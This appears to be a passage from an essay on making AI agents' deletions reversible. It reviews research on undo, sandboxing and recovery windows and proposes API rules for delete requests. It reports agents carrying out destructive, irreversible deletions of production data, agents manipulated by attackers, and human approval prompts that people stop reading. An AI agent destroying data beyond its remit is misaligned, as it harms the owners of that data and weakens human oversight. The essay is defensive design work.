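STRATUS rejects destructive commands that it can't reverse, or changes them into reversible ones. For example, it turns a file deletion into a soft deletion by moving the file to a backup volume.

Chen and colleagues tried the system on 13 repair problems using OpenAI's GPT-4o. It solved nine when it could undo a failed attempt and try again, three when it could retry without undoing, and two when it had only one attempt. The test was small and the model is now old, but the difference suggests that failed repairs often left the service harder to fix. The full system took about 11 times as long as a single attempt and cost about five times as much.

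The design assumes that only one agent changes the service at a time and that the undo restores the earlier state exactly. Losing an archive that no running service uses would not change the severity score, because it would not set off an alert.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes software with a similar weakness. The software takes a snapshot before a risky command, restores it if the command returns an error, and discards it if the command succeeds. A mistaken deletion usually succeeds, so the software would discard the snapshot the owner needed to recover the data.

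*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software for handling tasks that fail partway through. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car, the software first retries and looks for an alternative. If that fails, it uses a log of the agent's actions to cancel the earlier bookings in the right order. On complex problems, the software was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in both speed and token use than systems in which a language model plans the recovery.

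When the software finds no way to reverse an action, it assumes the action had no lasting effect. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification that may need more work. The assumption would be badly wrong for an API call that deletes data immediately.

The sandbox needs an error to trigger an undo, and RAC needs an error or a user-defined check. The PocketOS request returned no error because Railway did exactly what the agent asked. A recovery window suits this kind of mistake better because the data stays recoverable even when every system reports success.

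YoloFS takes a similar approach to files. It saves a snapshot after each command, shows the agent what changed and lets it return to an earlier snapshot. Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. The agents found and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject them before they became permanent. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed fewer responses from the user than they did without it.

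In effect, YoloFS gives files a recovery window that stays open until the user reviews the changes, so it doesn't expire over a weekend. But someone has to do the review, and a hurried user might accept everything. YoloFS also can't reverse a request that the agent has already sent to a cloud provider.

### A design for delete requests

These findings suggest five rules for a provider's API:

- Deletion starts a recovery window by default, whichever tool sends the request.
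- Deleting and purging require separate rights, and agents get only the first.
- The account's policy sets a minimum window that the sender can't shorten.
- The provider notifies a person when the window opens and again before it closes.
- The agent can undo its own deletions.

AWS already uses much of this design for encryption keys. It replies to a deletion request with the key's new status and the date after which it will delete the key, so the sender doesn't have to guess whether the deletion is final.

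That information would be useful for other resources too. MCP lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but Waghmare and Sufi note that these labels don't directly cover how to reverse an action or how long that remains possible. An agent choosing between two delete tools may therefore be unable to tell which has a recovery window.

Suppose the shop has a seven-day minimum, and its agent mistakes the real `orders` database for a test copy late on a Friday:

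1. At 17:00, the agent asks the provider to delete `orders` with a one-day window. The provider rejects the request because the window is too short.
2. At 17:01, the agent tries again with seven days. The provider takes the database offline and replies that it will destroy the data at 17:01 the following Friday. The reply includes an ID for undoing this deletion.
3. The provider sends a message to the phone of the person on call, naming the database, the credential and the deadline.
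4. At 17:03, the agent checks the website, finds it down and sends the undo request. The provider restores the database, but the connection drops before the reply arrives.
5. The agent sends the same undo request again. The provider recognizes the ID and replies that the database is already back.

The shop is offline for a few minutes. If the agent never checks the website, the person on call can restore the database. If that person misses the message, the staff still have more than four days to restore it after they return on Monday. If the agent tries to purge the database, the provider refuses.

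The ID matters because agents handle lost replies badly. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models in 2,880 pairs of trials on tasks such as wire transfers. The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. In the second trial of each pair, the server carried out the request but its reply was lost. The agents recovered in only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise complete. With simple retrying, they repeated an action in 53.3% of trials, for example by making the same payment twice. On the three tasks where the server could recognize a repeated request, sending an ID eliminated the duplicates and the agents always recovered.

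Repeating an undo request could reverse a later decision. For example, if the shop's owner deliberately deleted the database on Saturday, a delayed copy of Friday's undo request could restore it. Tying each ID to one deletion prevents this.

Letting agents undo deletions has some risk. An agent might restore personal data that a customer had asked the shop to erase, which is why the design lets it undo only its own deletions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent reset to an earlier point in its work can repeat actions it has already taken in the outside world, so it might delete the database a second time. The undo right still seems worthwhile, because the agent may be the only one watching at 17:03 on a Friday and the eight successes with YoloFS suggest that it can sometimes repair its own mistakes.

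### Scripts that expect immediate deletion

Developers have a reasonable objection to compulsory windows. According to Abdelwahab, automated test systems and deployment scripts relied on Railway's API to carry out requests immediately. With a delay, old resources could keep taking up names and storage and counting towards account limits, and a script that waits for the deletion to finish might wait for days.

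Most scripts, though, only need the resource to stop running and its name to become available. A provider can do both immediately and hide the data instead of destroying it. If someone has taken the old name, the provider can restore the resource under a new one. The script can continue as soon as the provider accepts the request. Railway applied its 48-hour window to API deletions within days of the PocketOS incident, which suggests that the change needn't be a large project. Abdelwahab doesn't mention any broken scripts, but he was writing too soon after the change to know whether there were any.

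Test systems that create and delete hundreds of databases a day may still need an exemption from recovery windows because of the cost. Sundarani recommends giving agents temporary databases for experiments. Prisma offers temporary databases that need no account and are deleted automatically after 72 hours, and an agent can reset them freely.

An exemption from a compulsory recovery window should depend on the resource itself, not on what the agent thinks it is deleting. If Railway had required a window for all volumes except staging ones, PocketOS's production volume would still have had one, whatever the agent guessed.

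### Prompts, approval and narrow tokens

Asking a person to approve each deletion could prevent both the outage and the loss, while a window can prevent only the loss. But people often stop reading the requests. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports, and that uninformative prompts were a factor in 31. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files.

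According to Anthropic, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Recovery windows suit this kind of oversight because a person who steps in after a deletion can still reverse it.

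Asking for approval less often is also risky. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recordings of an older Claude model at work. A rule based on whether an action changes anything would have produced 1,895 approval prompts in 1,209 harmless runs. Limiting the prompts to severe actions would have cut this to 1,087. But in 29 runs where an attacker had successfully manipulated the agent, the broader rule would have caught the harmful action in 18, and the narrower rule in only nine.

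With a recovery window, a company could require approval only for actions that nobody can reverse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends explicit authorization for such actions. An agent could then delete a test database without asking but would need a person's approval to purge it. Asking first still makes sense for a production database, where even a short outage is expensive.

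Tokens with narrow permissions, such as access only to staging, prevent some deletions from starting. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach and uses short-lived tokens, so there is no long-lived token in a file for an agent to find. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong resource, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

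Tokens help less when the task involves deleting things, as it did at DataTalks.Club. A token would have had to allow deleting the duplicate resources but not the real systems, and Grigorev himself missed that distinction when he approved the command.
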